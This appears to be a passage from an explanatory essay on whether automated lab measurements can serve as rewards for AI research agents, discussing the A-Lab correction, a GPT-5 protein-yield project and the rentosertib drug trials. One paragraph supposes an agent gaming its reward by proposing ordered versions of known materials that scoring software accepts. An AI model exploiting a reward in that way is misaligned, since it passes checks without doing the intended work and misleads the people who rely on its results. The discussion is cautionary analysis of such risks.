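The team replied in 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that they reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes. (These are not the 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues counted.) The X-ray data alone were inconclusive for the other four. The team also dropped one compound that it had included in the training data by mistake, and explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

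The two sides are partly answering different questions. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets. The A-Lab team can therefore count a sample as a success even when Leeman and colleagues consider it a known material. They still disagree about how well some of the patterns fit. The team's peer-reviewed reanalysis is good evidence that the A-Lab can usually make what people ask for, and the survey *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. But the original headline claim, that the A-Lab had made dozens of materials new to science, has not held up.

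Suppose a company had used the A-Lab's original assessments to reward an agent for discovering new compounds. The agent could have learned to propose ordered versions of known disordered materials, because these are often easy to make and the software accepts them. Repeating the experiment would not expose the mistake, because the same powder would produce the same pattern and lead to the same misinterpretation. Correcting the record of the 17-day experiment took more than two years, and the company would have finished training by then.

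A second kind of measurement would help, such as a test of which elements each crystal contains. *OPERA* (2026) takes a related approach to automated experiments with light, giving the agent separate reports on several physical conditions because a single score can omit some of them. The researchers then judge success against a reference that the agent never sees.

### From the measurement to the result people want

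An instrument can also measure the wrong thing accurately. In the GPT-5 project, robots tested most mixtures in the small wells of a plastic plate, and people later tested the best ones by hand in larger tubes. Of the six leading mixtures, the one with the lowest cost per gram in tubes, $422, produced the least protein in the wells, while the one that produced the most in the wells cost $466 per gram in tubes. Smith and colleagues think oxygen probably explains why yields differ between containers. The measurements in the wells varied a lot, so the reversal may partly be chance, but an agent rewarded only for its results in the wells might have discarded the mixture that was cheapest in tubes.

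The $422 mixture cost 40% less per gram than the best published one, which cost $698. GPT-5 was not responsible for all of the saving. Between rounds, people improved the DNA and the cell extract, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and gave it the paper describing the $698 mixture. If the company had rewarded GPT-5 for each improvement on the previous round, some of the reward would have been for the work people did. Comparing mixtures only within a round would avoid this.

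In drug research, the measurement is much further from the goal. Rentosertib is a drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib, Its AI-Empowered TNIK Inhibitor* (2026), the company used one AI system to choose the protein TNIK as a target and another to design a molecule that blocks it. A laboratory test can show within days how well a molecule blocks TNIK, but finding out whether blocking TNIK helps patients takes years.

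| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | The US drug regulator gives rentosertib orphan status, for treatments of rare diseases |
| 2024 | A paper describes the drug's discovery |
| 2025 | A paper reports a 12-week trial in 71 patients |
| July 2026 | The company announces a final-stage trial in 320 patients |
| September 2026 | The first patient in that trial receives a dose |
| 2029 or 2030 | Possible approval, if all goes well |

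In the 12-week trial, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* gives an average loss of 20.3 millilitres for the placebo group. This result is promising, but the trial was short and divided its 71 patients between several groups. The new trial lasts 52 weeks for each patient. Its lead investigator, quoted in Insilico Medicine (2026), expects approval to take three to four years from the start of the trial under favourable conditions.

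A company can use the laboratory test to reward the design of the molecule but not the choice of TNIK as its target, because a molecule could block TNIK perfectly and still do nothing for the disease. To reward that choice, the company would have to wait for evidence from patients. Even the final trial mainly measures how quickly patients lose lung capacity, which is a surrogate for living longer or feeling better.

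### Which measurements could serve as a reward

A laboratory measurement can meet all four conditions for scoring an oracle. The operators can specify a quantity such as grams of protein per litre, an instrument can record it, and the result can arrive within a day. Nobody has to read the proposal, because robots can carry it out. In the GPT-5 project, a program checked that each design was valid and that the equipment could run it. A company would want much stricter checks before letting robots make chemicals or organisms from proposals nobody has read.

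The A-Lab would have failed the first condition if its operators had rewarded "new materials", since they had not defined "new" in a way that other chemists accepted. It also didn't fully meet the second, because people analysed the pattern by hand when the automatic fit was poor. Clinical trials fail the last two conditions because they take too long and doctors need to know what they are giving to patients.

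The best problems for this kind of reward are those in which the instrument measures nearly everything people want, such as the flow through a pump, the colour of a nanoparticle or the yield of a chemical process. A search for better superconductors might also qualify, since an instrument can measure electrical resistance directly, although a useful material must also be affordable and durable. Making a predicted compound is further from the goal, because a compound can exist without being useful. The gap is wider still for batteries that have to last ten years and drugs that have to help patients, where a quick measurement can reward only one step of the research.
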